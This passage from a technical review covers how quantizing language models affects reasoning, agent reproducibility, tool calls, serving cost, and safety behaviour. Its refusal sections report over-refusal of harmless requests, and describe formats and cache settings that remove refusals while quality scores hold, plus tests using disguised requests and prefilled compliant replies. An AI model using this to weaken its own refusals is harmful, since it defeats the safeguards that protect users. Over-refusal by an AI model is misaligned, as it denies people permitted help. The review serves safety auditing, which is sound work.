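The formula is an approximation, because the risk of a flip varies from token to token. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) compared a 3-bit model with its 16-bit reference on identical text. The KL divergence at each position had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the reference model's uncertainty. Suppose 4 tokens in a 100-token reply each have a 25% chance of flipping and the other 96 have none. The average risk is still 1%, but the reply stays identical only 32% of the time, less often than the formula predicts. Differences in risk between replies raise the share that stay identical. If half of all 100-token replies have a 2% risk per token and the other half have none, 57% stay identical.

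The gap between the compressed and reference models widens once their texts differ. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* measured this for models that handle images and text, using two compression methods with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. After the two models first chose different tokens, their next-token distributions were 2.84 times as far apart as on shared text with one method and 3.91 times with the other.

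A different text can still lead to the same answer. The same study proves a limit on how much one decision matters. Let $V(a)$ be the expected quality of the final output if the model picks token $a$ and then continues by a fixed rule. Compressing that one decision changes the expected quality by at most

$$\mathrm{TV} \times \big(\max_a V(a) - \min_a V(a)\big),$$

where TV is the total variation at that position. If TV is 0.03, and the best and worst tokens lead to a correct answer 90% and 70% of the time, the loss is at most 0.6 percentage points. If every token leads to the same answer, there is no loss.

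A changed token is a poor predictor of whether the rest of the output will change much. The compressed and reference models preferred different tokens at 24.1% of the positions the compressed model reached. Only 5.1% of positions both had such a mismatch and were among the fifth where the choice of token most affected the following text, close to the 4.8% expected if the two properties were unrelated.

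### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often in thousands of tokens. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested such models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks for Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, using the better of the GPTQ and AWQ results.

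| Parameters | 16-bit accuracy | Change at 4 bits (points) | Change at 3 bits (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −1.4 | −10.7 |
| 7 billion | 63.3% | +0.6 | −4.5 |
| 14 billion | 71.9% | −1.6 | −2.8 |
| 32 billion | 74.5% | −0.8 | −3.2 |

Accuracy fell more on harder problems. With weights, activations and cache all at 4 bits, the largest of these models lost 4.2 points on competition mathematics (AIME), 1.4 on MATH-500 and nothing on GSM8K, the easiest of the three.

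The abstract of that study says that quantized models do not write longer outputs, but its own results support this only for mild compression. With 3-bit weights, or with everything at 4 bits, outputs tended to get longer, especially in the smallest model. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, found that reasoning can also lengthen at 4 bits, even when accuracy holds steady. These are some of their averages over six reasoning benchmarks:

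| Build | Accuracy change (points) | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 4-bit GPTQ | −0.9 | +12% |
| Qwen3-4B, 3-bit GPTQ | −5.4 | +49% |
| Qwen3-4B, 3-bit AWQ | −26.8 | +276% |
| Qwen3-30B, 4-bit GPTQ | −0.2 | +4% |
| Qwen3-30B, 4-bit plain rounding | +0.8 | +43% |
| Qwen3-30B, 3-bit GPTQ | −0.1 | +19% |

Each benchmark had at most 100 questions, so accuracy changes of about a point may be chance. The increases in length are too large and consistent to dismiss as chance, and they depend heavily on the method.

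Some of the extra text does harm. Lotfi and colleagues found that 3-bit AWQ lowered the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 from 85.6% to 47.0% and lengthened its reasoning from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. They sorted the errors with GPT-5 after checking its labels against their own. In 139 of the 265 wrong answers, the compressed model had reached the correct solution and then failed to give it as the final answer. The 16-bit model did this in 19 of its 72 wrong answers.

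The positions with the most divergence often held words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which open a new line of reasoning. To test whether these words contributed to the errors, Lotfi and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from the logits of 50 of them. On average across benchmarks and quantization settings, this shortened the 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning by 12% to 23% without lowering its accuracy. Penalizing 50 random tokens instead had almost no effect.

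### Calibrating on the compressed model's own text

As a compressed model writes, its own output becomes part of its context. Fixed calibration texts don't contain that output, though reasoning text resembles it more closely. Von Rad and colleagues found no significant gain from calibrating quantized models on reasoning text, but Lian and colleagues found a large gain for a 3-bit GPTQ build of Qwen3-4B. Calibrating it on mathematical reasoning written by the 16-bit model, instead of on Wikipedia text, raised average accuracy from 28% to 65% and shortened its reasoning from about 30,000 tokens to 12,000.

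On-policy calibration goes further and uses text that the compressed model itself writes. The method in *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* works in rounds:

1. The compressed model writes answers to the calibration prompts.
2. At each position, the software compares the two models' logits. It looks for places where the reference model's preferred token has lost some or all of its lead.
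3. It tries both the preferred token and its main rival, lets the compressed model continue from each for a few tokens, and measures how far the two continuations diverge.
4. It adjusts the quantization settings, giving most weight to positions where the lead shrank and the choice changes what follows.

The next round starts with new answers because the adjusted model reaches different contexts. After one update, only 9.4% of the selected positions were selected again, even when matched only by prompt and position.

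Using the model's own text with equal weight on every position delayed the first changed token by an average of 3.54 tokens but lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points, so the full method also preserves the model's behaviour on the original prompts. With 4-bit weights and 6-bit activations, it gave Qwen3-VL-8B an average accuracy of 73.4% on five image-and-text benchmarks, compared with 71.6% for the best competing method and 76.6% without compression. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, its advantage on this model was one point, and another model scored slightly lower than with the best competing method. Five rounds of the procedure also gave lower accuracy than one, so it needs tuning.

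Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Right On Q*, apply the same idea to long reasoning, but retrain the weights instead of only calibrating. The compressed model writes a response, the 16-bit model computes its next-token distribution at every position, and training moves the compressed model's distribution towards that one. The compressed model learns how to continue after its own mistakes. Before this training, a 2-bit copy of Qwen3-1.7B repeated itself more as it went on, with repeated tokens making up 6.7% of about the first 4,000 tokens and 21.1% of those beyond about 8,000. After 100 training steps, the share was about 1% throughout.

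The gains were largest on long problems. A 2-bit Qwen3-8B scored 44.1% on AIME, compared with 28.2% for the best earlier training method, but this was still far below the 16-bit model's 71.9%. The 3-bit version scored 67.0%.

### Agents and the prefix cache

An agent is a model that works in steps, calling tools such as a database search and reading the results. At each step it receives the whole conversation again. Serving software saves time through prefix caching, which reuses the keys and values it already computed for the earlier part. This should not affect the output, but it changes the order of the arithmetic. The software computed many of the stored values one token at a time as the model wrote, whereas without the cache it would recompute them in large batches.

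*Same Request, Different Answer* (Patodiya, 2026) measured the effect on 80 tool-use tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Each run through a task, called an episode, took about ten requests. Patodiya used greedy decoding and sent one request at a time, so other users' requests couldn't affect the arithmetic. With caching off, repeating the whole test reproduced every token in all ten configurations.

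For Qwen2.5-7B in llama.cpp, turning on caching changed 36.2% of episodes at 16 bits and 75.0% at 4 bits when the tasks were run in a single order. An episode counted as changed if any token or the number of requests differed. Over ten random task orders, caching changed an average of 37.4% of episodes at 16 bits, 59.5% at 8 bits, 82.5% at 4 bits and 77.1% at 3 bits.

These percentages compare each build with itself, so they don't measure how far the 4-bit build has drifted from the 16-bit model. To separate the causes, Patodiya expanded the 4-bit weights back into a 16-bit file, which kept their rounded values but let llama.cpp use its ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. The cached comparisons in the table are averages over the same four task orders.

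| Weights | What changes between the two runs | Episodes that differ |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | caching on or off | 37.5% |
| 4-bit | caching on or off | 81.9% |
| 4-bit, expanded to 16 | caching on or off | 33.4% |
| 16-bit against expanded 4-bit | rounding of the weights, caching off | 96% |
| expanded against ordinary 4-bit | arithmetic, caching off | 78% |

Caching causes divergence even in the uncompressed model. Quantization more than doubles it, mainly through the special arithmetic that llama.cpp uses for quantized weights. This arithmetic rounds activations to 8 bits and switches routines according to how many tokens it processes together. Patodiya did not determine which of the two matters more. Near-ties were about equally common in all formats, but caching typically changed a margin by 0.028 logits at 16 bits and 0.16 at 4 bits. Separately, rounding the weights changed 77 of the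 80 episodes even with caching off.

Caching also caused divergence in 54% to 63% of 16-bit episodes in vLLM, but Patodiya didn't test quantized weights there. Another engine could handle quantized weights differently.

The changes from caching did not clearly make results worse. The models solved too few of the agent tasks for a useful comparison, so Patodiya also ran the 4-bit build on 500 GSM8K problems. Caching changed the text of 45.4% of the solutions, but only 12 answers changed between right and wrong. Nine became right and three became wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

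Any of these changes is a problem for an operator who has to replay an agent's run. llama.cpp has a second cache, on by default, that stores whole conversations and can reuse them in later work. Repeating the same 80 tasks changed 38.8% of episodes with this cache on and 1.2% with it off. Turning it off made requests only 5% slower, since ordinary prefix caching still worked. An exact replay also requires the same cache contents at the start, which depend on what the server processed before.

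### Tool calls under compression

An agent can make many more mistakes with little change in its task score if it has room to recover from them. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* tested agents on τ²-bench, where a model helps a simulated customer and may make up to ten failed tool calls per task. In the telecom tasks with 4-bit AWQ, the share of Gemma-4-31B's calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%, but its score fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%. Counting any of these runs with more than two failed calls as a failure widened the score gap from 1.3 to 16.7 points.

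Gemma-4-31B was an extreme case. Of ten combinations of model and task type, only one other had a significant increase in such errors, from 0.3% to 1.2% of calls. 8-bit weights caused no significant increase in any of the ten. But a steady score, like the one Migdał found for 4-bit Qwen3.8 on Terminal-Bench, doesn't rule out an increase in these errors. Operators can check for one by counting failed calls in the logs.

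Results about recovery are less stable. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit builds on 20 order-management tasks in which a tool temporarily failed. Among tasks that both builds of Qwen2.5-7B could do without the failure, the 8-bit build's recovery rate was 35 percentage points higher than the 4-bit build's under one prompt and 50 points lower under another. Counting only tasks that both builds can do can also hide a loss. Under one prompt, the two builds of Llama-3.1-8B recovered equally well on the nine tasks they could both do, but the 8-bit build was 28.3 points ahead over all 20 because it could do many more of them without the failure.

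### Cost per answer

Hosts charge by the token, but users need solved problems. The cost of one is

$$\text{cost per solved problem} = \frac{\text{price per token} \times \text{average tokens per attempt}}{\text{share of attempts that succeed}}.$$

People who run their own models can use time per token in place of price. Lian and colleagues found that models generated tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast with 4-bit weights as with 16-bit ones, so reasoning that is 43% longer would cancel the gain. Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, at 16 bits and 292 seconds at 4 bits. On a busy server, longer outputs also delay other requests. In a test with 64 requests at a time, 10% more reasoning lowered throughput from 0.055 to 0.047 requests per second.

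On a marketplace, a host that charges less per token can cost more per answer if its outputs are longer. collectgarbage compared three OpenRouter endpoints for GLM 5.2, the developer's own in FP8 and two from other hosts in FP4. Each endpoint was given 30 hard mathematics problems three times, for a total of 90 requests. This is a single blog study, though its author fixed the definitions and main outcome in advance.

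| Endpoint | Listed price | Solved | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI, FP8 | reference | 88 of 90 | reference |
| DeepInfra, FP4 | 32% lower | 82 of 90 | 11% higher |
| Parasail, FP4 | same | 85 of 90 | 40% higher |

The FP4 endpoints typically used 6% to 7% more tokens per problem, too few to explain these costs. For DeepInfra, the lower price, 6% more tokens and fewer solved problems would give a relative cost per solved problem of $0.68 \times 1.06 \times 88/82 = 0.77$, still a discount of 23%. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from runaways, which are outputs that reach the limit of 65,536 tokens without an answer. On Parasail, two runaways accounted for 27% of the spending and 95% of the premium. If a normal answer takes 4,000 tokens, a runaway rate of 2% raises the average token count by 31%.

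The study can't show that FP4 causes runaways. The two FP4 endpoints had five runaways between them and the FP8 endpoint had none, but an endpoint with a true rate of 2% would have none in 90 requests about 16% of the time. The choice of problems also favoured FP8, because collectgarbage kept only problems that Z.AI's endpoint had solved on a first attempt. During selection, that endpoint had runaways on 4 of the 45 candidate problems. The hosts may differ in software as well as precision.

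The runaway outputs contained fewer words such as "wait" than normal outputs did, so penalizing those words might not prevent runaways. Limiting output length would cap the cost of each runaway, but a low limit would also cut off some long, correct solutions.

DeepSeek V4 Flash, which its developer trained for FP4, had costs per solved problem closer to what its listed prices implied. One FP4 endpoint had a listed discount of 36% and an actual discount of 33% per solved problem. Another cost 15% more per solved problem than its listed price implied, because of a single runaway output.

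## Refusal and other safety behaviour after compression

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and compression can change how often the models do so. Rounding weights to 8 bits has made little difference in the studies so far. At 4 bits, some builds refuse less often than their reference models, some refuse more often, and many refuse about as often. An operator cannot reliably tell from benchmark scores or perplexity which kind of build they have.

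### Measuring refusal

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests it declines, and researchers usually measure it with requests that only sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process. A test needs both numbers, because a model that declines everything has a perfect refusal rate.

When a test produces thousands of replies, the judge that labels them is usually a list of refusal phrases or another language model, and both make mistakes. Suppose a judge correctly flags 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If compression raises the true share of harmful replies from 10% to 20%, the measured share rises from 12.5% to 20%, which is 7.5 points instead of 10. This holds only if the judge's error rates are the same for both models. If compression changes how a model words its refusals,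 the measured share can change even when the true share doesn't.

Phrase lists are especially prone to this. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Qwen3-4B that its developer had trained to offer safe alternatives instead of flat refusals. Every reply to a dangerous request began with a statement that the request was illegal, but the phrase list detected no refusals.

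Multiple-choice safety tests measure what a model knows about safety, not whether it refuses. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested a copy of Llama-3.1-8B whose tendency to refuse had been deliberately removed. It gave safe replies to 63% of difficult open-ended questions, compared with 93% for the original. Both models scored 73.9% on a multiple-choice safety test.

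### Audits with conflicting results

Researchers have disagreed from the start about how compression affects refusal. As Prosvirnin and colleagues summarize it, an early audit, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), found that compression could weaken or strengthen the tendency to refuse, and that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness. Much of the other early evidence came from a few quantization methods that use no calibration text, so *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the mainstream methods as well.

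Kharinaev and colleagues compared four methods on two models, using 1,067 open-ended questions they had chosen for difficulty. The table shows the share of replies labelled safe by a language model, whose labels matched those of human readers 92% of the time.

| Build | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit reference | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
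| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | 70.1% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 77.9% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method on Llama and the least safe on Mistral. Using fewer bits didn't always make a model less safe, since the 2-bit AQLM build of Llama gave more safe replies than the 4-bit QuIP# build. The study later grew to 66 quantized variants. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports that the larger study found no method consistently safest.

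The share of safe replies can also fall partly because a compressed model produces more broken text. Five linguists rated 78.8% of replies from the 2-bit QuIP# build of Llama as safe, compared with 90.6% for the reference model. Unsafe replies rose from 7.4% to 13.5%, and gibberish or repetition rose from 0.7% to 6.3%. The increase in gibberish or repetition therefore accounts for nearly half of the fall in safe replies.

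Prosvirnin and colleagues found much smaller changes. They tested six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters at 8 bits and in the 4-bit NF4 format. On 313 dangerous requests, refusal rates changed by at most 3.5 percentage points and the share of harmful replies by at most 2.9.

They also checked each model's internal state just before the reply for signs that the model had recognised danger. Their method finds the words this state is closest to producing and counts those related to safety. In the 16-bit Qwen3-1.7B, the count was higher for a dangerous request than for a harmless lookalike about 90% of the time. In the 4-bit build this fell to about 85%, while the share of harmful replies went from 20.4% to 18.8%. A weaker internal signal may be a reason to test a build more closely, but here it didn't correspond to worse behaviour.

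### Steady quality, fewer refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested the common shortcut of running safety tests on a build only if its quality looks suspicious. The audit covers 51 combinations of model and number format. It includes six models with up to about 7 billion parameters in GGUF formats from 8 bits down to 2, plus five AWQ builds and six GPTQ builds. Kadadekar measured quality by the outputs' similarity to reference answers and by a coherence score. The safety tests covered refusal, truthfulness, bias and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

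Kadadekar calls a row a hidden danger if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine rows met this definition, and a tenth missed it because its quality fell by 2.12 points. The quality measure in the table is BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
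| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K (near miss) | −2.12 | −11.36 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |

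Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds are among the nine. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost refusals too, but their quality also collapsed, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

BERTScore rose by more than 8 points in the two builds that lost the most refusals. The definition counts any rise in quality as harmless, but a change that large is a sign that the outputs are very different. A limit of 2 points in either direction would have flagged four of the nine builds. The other five would still have passed, despite refusal losses of 12 to 23 points.

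The GGUF formats held up better. In the popular Q4_K_M format, the refusal rate measured by the language-model judge changed by at most 2.73 points across the six models. The audit's full set of checks still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds. For Mistral-7B in Q4_K_M, phrase matching and the judge gave refusal rates 65 points apart, so the method of detecting refusals can affect the measured rate far more than quantization does. Kadadekar treats the slightly larger Q5_K_M as the most compressed format reasonable to consider, and only after a safety review.

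To check the judge, Kadadekar had a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies. Its labels matched the judge's on 89.9% of them, and none of the ten rows in the table changed category. No human labelled the replies, so both models could have made the same errors.

Kadadekar also found that, in all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. This is roughly what would happen if quality and safety were unrelated, since six coin tosses all land the same way only 2 times in 64. The result is a good reason not to use quality as a stand-in for safety, but it doesn't show that improving quality harms safety.

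### The refusal-template screen

Models usually open their refusals with a few stock phrases. In the builds that lost refusals, Kadadekar found that the remaining refusals had more varied openings and were longer. The Refusal Template Stability Index turns this into a score,

$$\mathrm{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i,$$

where each $\phi_i$ is the size of one change from the reference model, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The four changes are in the share of refusals with the most common opening, the proportion of distinct openings, how evenly the openings are spread, and the average length of a refusal. The weights $w_i$ are proportional to how strongly each change correlated with lost refusals in the audit.

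With a cutoff of 0.10, the index classed 23 of the 45 compressed builds as low risk, and none of the ten builds in the table was among them. The proportion of distinct openings alone worked almost as well, with one of the ten falling in a low-risk group of the same size.

These figures come from the same builds that Kadadekar used to set the weights, scaling and cutoff. Refitting the weights and scaling with one build left out at a time gave the same result, but the choice of features and cutoff already reflected all ten cases. Even without this overlap, 10 out of 10 would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. All 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds also scored above the cutoff, so part of the success may come from distinguishing between formats. Kadadekar says the index needs recalibrating before use on other models or software.

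The index also saves little work. To compute it, an operator has to send harmful requests to the build and collect the refusals, which is most of the work of measuring the refusal rate directly.

### Two 4-bit shifts of opposite sign

Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B to see whether 4-bit quantization changes refusal in a consistent direction or only adds noise. Kaya recorded the main tests and decision rules in a private repository, not a public registry, before collecting the data for them.

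There were two test settings. The first supplied a compliant opening to the reply to a harmful request and tested whether the model continued to comply. The second disguised the wording of the request, and the model wrote the whole reply.

Kaya used an 8-bit build of each model as the null comparison. Rerunning the 16-bit models reproduced every token, but only 7% to 35% of the 8-bit replies were identical to the 16-bit ones. The judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of requests in the three models. These changes largely cancelled out, so the share of harmful replies moved by no more than 1.2 points. An audit that only counted changed labels would have reported damage where average behaviour had barely changed, so Kaya tested the net shift with McNemar's test.

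| Change in harmful replies at 4 bits (points) | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply already begun | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Disguised request | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the changes of +6.2 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −10.3 points for Llama-3.2-3B are statistically significant. For Qwen2.5-3B, 68 of 562 requests got a harmful reply only from the 4-bit build, and 33 got one only from the reference model. Llama-3.2-3B went from fulfilling 45.0% of disguised requests to fulfilling 34.8%.

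The size of the Qwen2.5-3B shift depends heavily on who labels the replies. Kaya labelled 800 of them by hand without knowing which build had written each one, and found a shift of 19.4 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The judge missed many replies that Kaya counted as harmful. Most replies were cut off by a length limit, and the judge tended not to count a reply as harmful if the cutoff came before the harmful content.

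The 4-bit Llama's refusal rate also rose by 5.7 points on harmless requests written in the same disguised style, but hardly changed on plainly worded harmless requests. The model had become more sensitive to the style of writing, which does not make it safer in a useful sense. The 4-bit Qwen3-4B refused 8.6 points fewer of the harmless requests in that style. Kaya hadn't registered this comparison in advance.

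### What sets the direction of the shift

The weights of a 4-bit build are the original weights $W$ plus a rounding error $E$. Kaya tested whether any error of that size would push a given model in the same direction, which would make the direction a property of the model. Kaya made six versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with random errors of the same size, three by shuffling the real errors within small groups of weights and three by drawing Gaussian noise. The average shifts were close to zero, at +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, but individual versions could still shift a lot, ranging from −7.3 to +6.5 points in Llama.

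Kaya also scaled the real error $E$ by a factor $a$, giving models with weights $W + aE$. In the table, the loss is the rise in nats per token on the reference model's own replies to harmless requests.

| $a$ | Qwen2.5-3B shift (points) | Qwen2.5-3B loss | Llama-3.2-3B shift (points) | Llama-3.2-3B loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.0 | +0.131 | +3.7 | +0.061 |
| ½ | +2.7 | +0.033 | −5.8 | +0.005 |
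| 1 | +6.2 | +0.144 | −10.3 | +0.038 |
| 2 | +10.7 | +0.855 | −17.8 | +0.224 |

Reversing the rounding errors reversed the estimated shift in both models. Neither reversed shift is significant by itself, but each differs clearly from the shift in the real build. The direction of the shift therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding errors.

The loss grows roughly with the square of the error, as KL divergence does, while the shift in refusal grows roughly in proportion to the error, as flips do. Halving Llama's error made the loss more than seven times smaller, but more than half of the shift in refusal remained. A loss of 0.005 would probably go unnoticed in a perplexity check, but at that loss the model already complied 5.8 points less often.

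Two builds with the same number of bits can behave differently because the pattern of errors matters. AWQ raised harmful replies in Qwen2.5-3B by 4.8 points, much like plain rounding, but hardly changed Llama-3.2-3B. MXFP4, which had the highest loss of any usable build in both models, left Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour almost unchanged and lowered Llama's compliance with disguised requests by 16 points. Q4_K_M didn't significantly shift either model, but plain rounding at the same 5 bits per weight shifted Qwen2.5-3B by 4.1 points.

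Nothing Kaya measured predicts which builds will shift, so the advice is to use 8 bits where memory allows and otherwise to compare each 4-bit build with its own reference model. Kaya tested three small models with one reply per request, used no random sampling in the main tests, and was the only human labeller.

### Why the two audits differ

Kadadekar and Kaya both found that Q4_K_M changed refusal very little. Text quality did not predict changes in refusal in one study, and likelihood did not in the other. Both studies also examined the refusal direction, a direction in a model's activations that largely controls whether it refuses, but neither study's measurement of it can replace testing the model's replies. In Kadadekar's audit, the direction kept almost the same orientation in every AWQ and GPTQ build, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Kaya found that 4-bit rounding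 moved the activations along this direction even in settings where the behaviour stayed the same.

Kadadekar's and Kaya's results conflict for Llama-3.2-3B, which both tested. Kadadekar found that refusals fell by 22.7 points under AWQ and 20.9 points under GPTQ. On Kaya's disguised requests, the AWQ build behaved like the reference model, and the GPTQ build complied 5.2 points less often.

Differences in the tests could account for some of this. Kadadekar's refusal figures come from a standard set of openly harmful requests, which a model may handle differently from disguised ones. The tests also measure different outcomes, since a reply can avoid refusing without doing what the user asked. The two researchers made their builds with different software, which produced different rounding errors, and by Kaya's result that could be enough to change the direction.

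In Kadadekar's audit, though, the AWQ and GPTQ builds lost similar amounts, with drops of 62 and 68 points in one model, 23 and 21 in another, and 16 and 12 in a third. The two methods produce different rounding errors, so their losses shouldn't match this well if the direction and size of a shift depend on the specific error. A shared cause would explain the match better, and the serving software is one candidate. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds through Ollama, made the AWQ and GPTQ builds with other tools, and compared all the builds of a model with the same reference row. If the software formatted the prompts differently, part of the loss would not come from rounding. Running the 16-bit model in the same software as the AWQ and GPTQ builds would test this. Kaya ran this kind of test in llama.cpp, comparing each GGUF build with a 16-bit model.

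### Quantizing the cache

Eight-bit precision seems safe for weights, but not always for the key-value cache. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tested 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, leaving the weights at 16 bits and rounding only the cache. The main measure was the share of the reference model's refusals that turned into compliance, measured mostly on 520 harmful requests.

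The precision at which refusal broke down varied widely between models. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals, Mistral-7B 15.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 0.8%. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. In some cases refusal broke down at a lower precision in larger models, but size didn't prevent the breakdown. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, was safe at 4 bits, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 lost 98.4% of its refusals at 2 bits.

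Perplexity was a misleading guide to how many refusals a model lost. It rose by only 3% in the Mistral-7B build that lost 15.2% of its refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B with a 3-bit cache, it rose to 31, but the model lost only 1.7% of its refusals.

Ordinary serving settings can cause the same problem. In vLLM, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one FP8 cache format and 7.1% with a more precise one. The first format has four values between consecutive powers of two, and the second has eight. With a simulated cache that used evenly spaced 8-bit values, the model lost 0.2%. An FP8 cache was also among the changes that caused a real loss of accuracy in Kübler and colleagues' tests of Llama-3.1-8B.

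The researchers attribute the damage to outlier channels, which are positions in the key and value vectors with unusually large ranges. As with outlier activations, a scale wide enough to cover them rounds away most of the variation in the smaller channels. When refusal depends on those smaller channels, the model can stop refusing while most of its other text hardly suffers. To test this, the researchers gave every channel its own scale in each model's most sensitive layer, with that layer's cache stored at 3 bits. This restored all the lost refusals in Gemma-2-9B and 55% of them in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Qwen, the channels that matter for refusal partly overlap with the outliers, so finer scales help less.

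The measure counts only refusals that disappear, so it can't show whether a model has become more permissive or just less able to distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, but it also refused 85.2% of safe ones, up from 2.0%, so it had mostly lost that ability.

### Bias and a precision floor for each behaviour

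Refusal can survive extreme weight compression. *QuantiBias* tested Qwen3.6-27B at precisions from 16 bits down to 1.13 bits per weight, with the precisions measured from the files rather than taken from their labels. The model refused 97.9% of directly harmful requests at 16 bits and 97.7% at the lowest precision. Over-refusal stayed near 33%, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions about social bias stayed near 97%.

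Open-ended answers were less reassuring. When questions in eight languages invited a stereotype, a judge from a different model family found one in 24% to 27% of the quantized builds' answers. This test doesn't establish the paper's claim that increased bias is the main side effect of quantization, because it has no 16-bit result for comparison and the rate barely changed between 5.2 and 1.1 bits. A second test supports the claim better, with the share of biased continuations rising from 13.5% at 5.2 bits to 23.0% at 2.8 bits.

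The choice of judge affected both the measured rate of stereotyping and how that rate changed with compression. A small Qwen judge flagged stereotypes in only 4.2% of the same open-ended answers at 5.2 bits, rising to 7.8% at the lowest precision. Based on that judge alone, the problem would seem minor but clearly related to compression.

The paper's explanation is that training reinforces refusal directly and gives it a wide margin, while a model's choice not to volunteer a stereotype has a narrow one. The paper combines this with the Gaussian flip formula to derive a minimum precision for each behaviour. Each extra bit halves the rounding noise, so its scale at $b$ bits is $\sqrt{\kappa}\,2^{-b}$, where $\kappa$ measures how sensitive the behaviour is to weight errors. If a decision has margin $m$, keeping the chance of a flip at or below $\alpha$ requires

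$$b \ge \log_2\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}\;z_{1-\alpha}}{m},$$

where $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the number of standard deviations that Gaussian noise exceeds with probability $\alpha$. Every halving of the margin costs one more bit. If a refusal with a margin of 8 is safe at 2 bits, an equally sensitive behaviour with a margin of 1 needs 5 bits.

The paper derives this floor but doesn't measure it for any behaviour. The floor also averages over many possible rounding errors, whereas an operator serves one build with one fixed error. In Kaya's experiments, that error could push refusal up or down at the same bit width. The formula helps explain why one precision might not suit every behaviour, but it can't be used to certify a particular build.

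### Other methods, larger models and deliberate edits

Most of the evidence on refusal comes from quantized models. For pruning, *QuantiBias* cites a 2024 study of pruning and quantization by Xu, Gupta and colleagues, which found that the safety of generated text can decline while task accuracy holds. For low-rank truncation, *Decomposed Trust* (2025) examines privacy, resistance to adversarial inputs, ethics and fairness. It also uses gradients to find the layers that contribute most to these behaviours, which could help developers choose what to compress.

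Most evidence on honesty comes from truthfulness tests, which check whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Kharinaev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues in which 2-bit GPTQ significantly reduced truthfulness but left social biases largely unchanged. A model can pass such a test and still misreport what it has done, so the result is weak evidence about that kind of honesty.

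There is also less evidence on large models. Kadadekar tested models up to about 7 billion parameters and Kaya up to 4 billion. The cache study went up to 72 billion but did not compress the weights. *QuantiBias* includes one model with quantized weights and just over 30 billion parameters, Gemma-4-31B, which refused about 96% of harmful requests at both 4.9 and 2.2 bits. Kharinaev and colleagues review earlier studies of quantized models with 70 billion parameters or more, but those studies used multiple-choice questions about truthfulness and bias and didn't test refusal.

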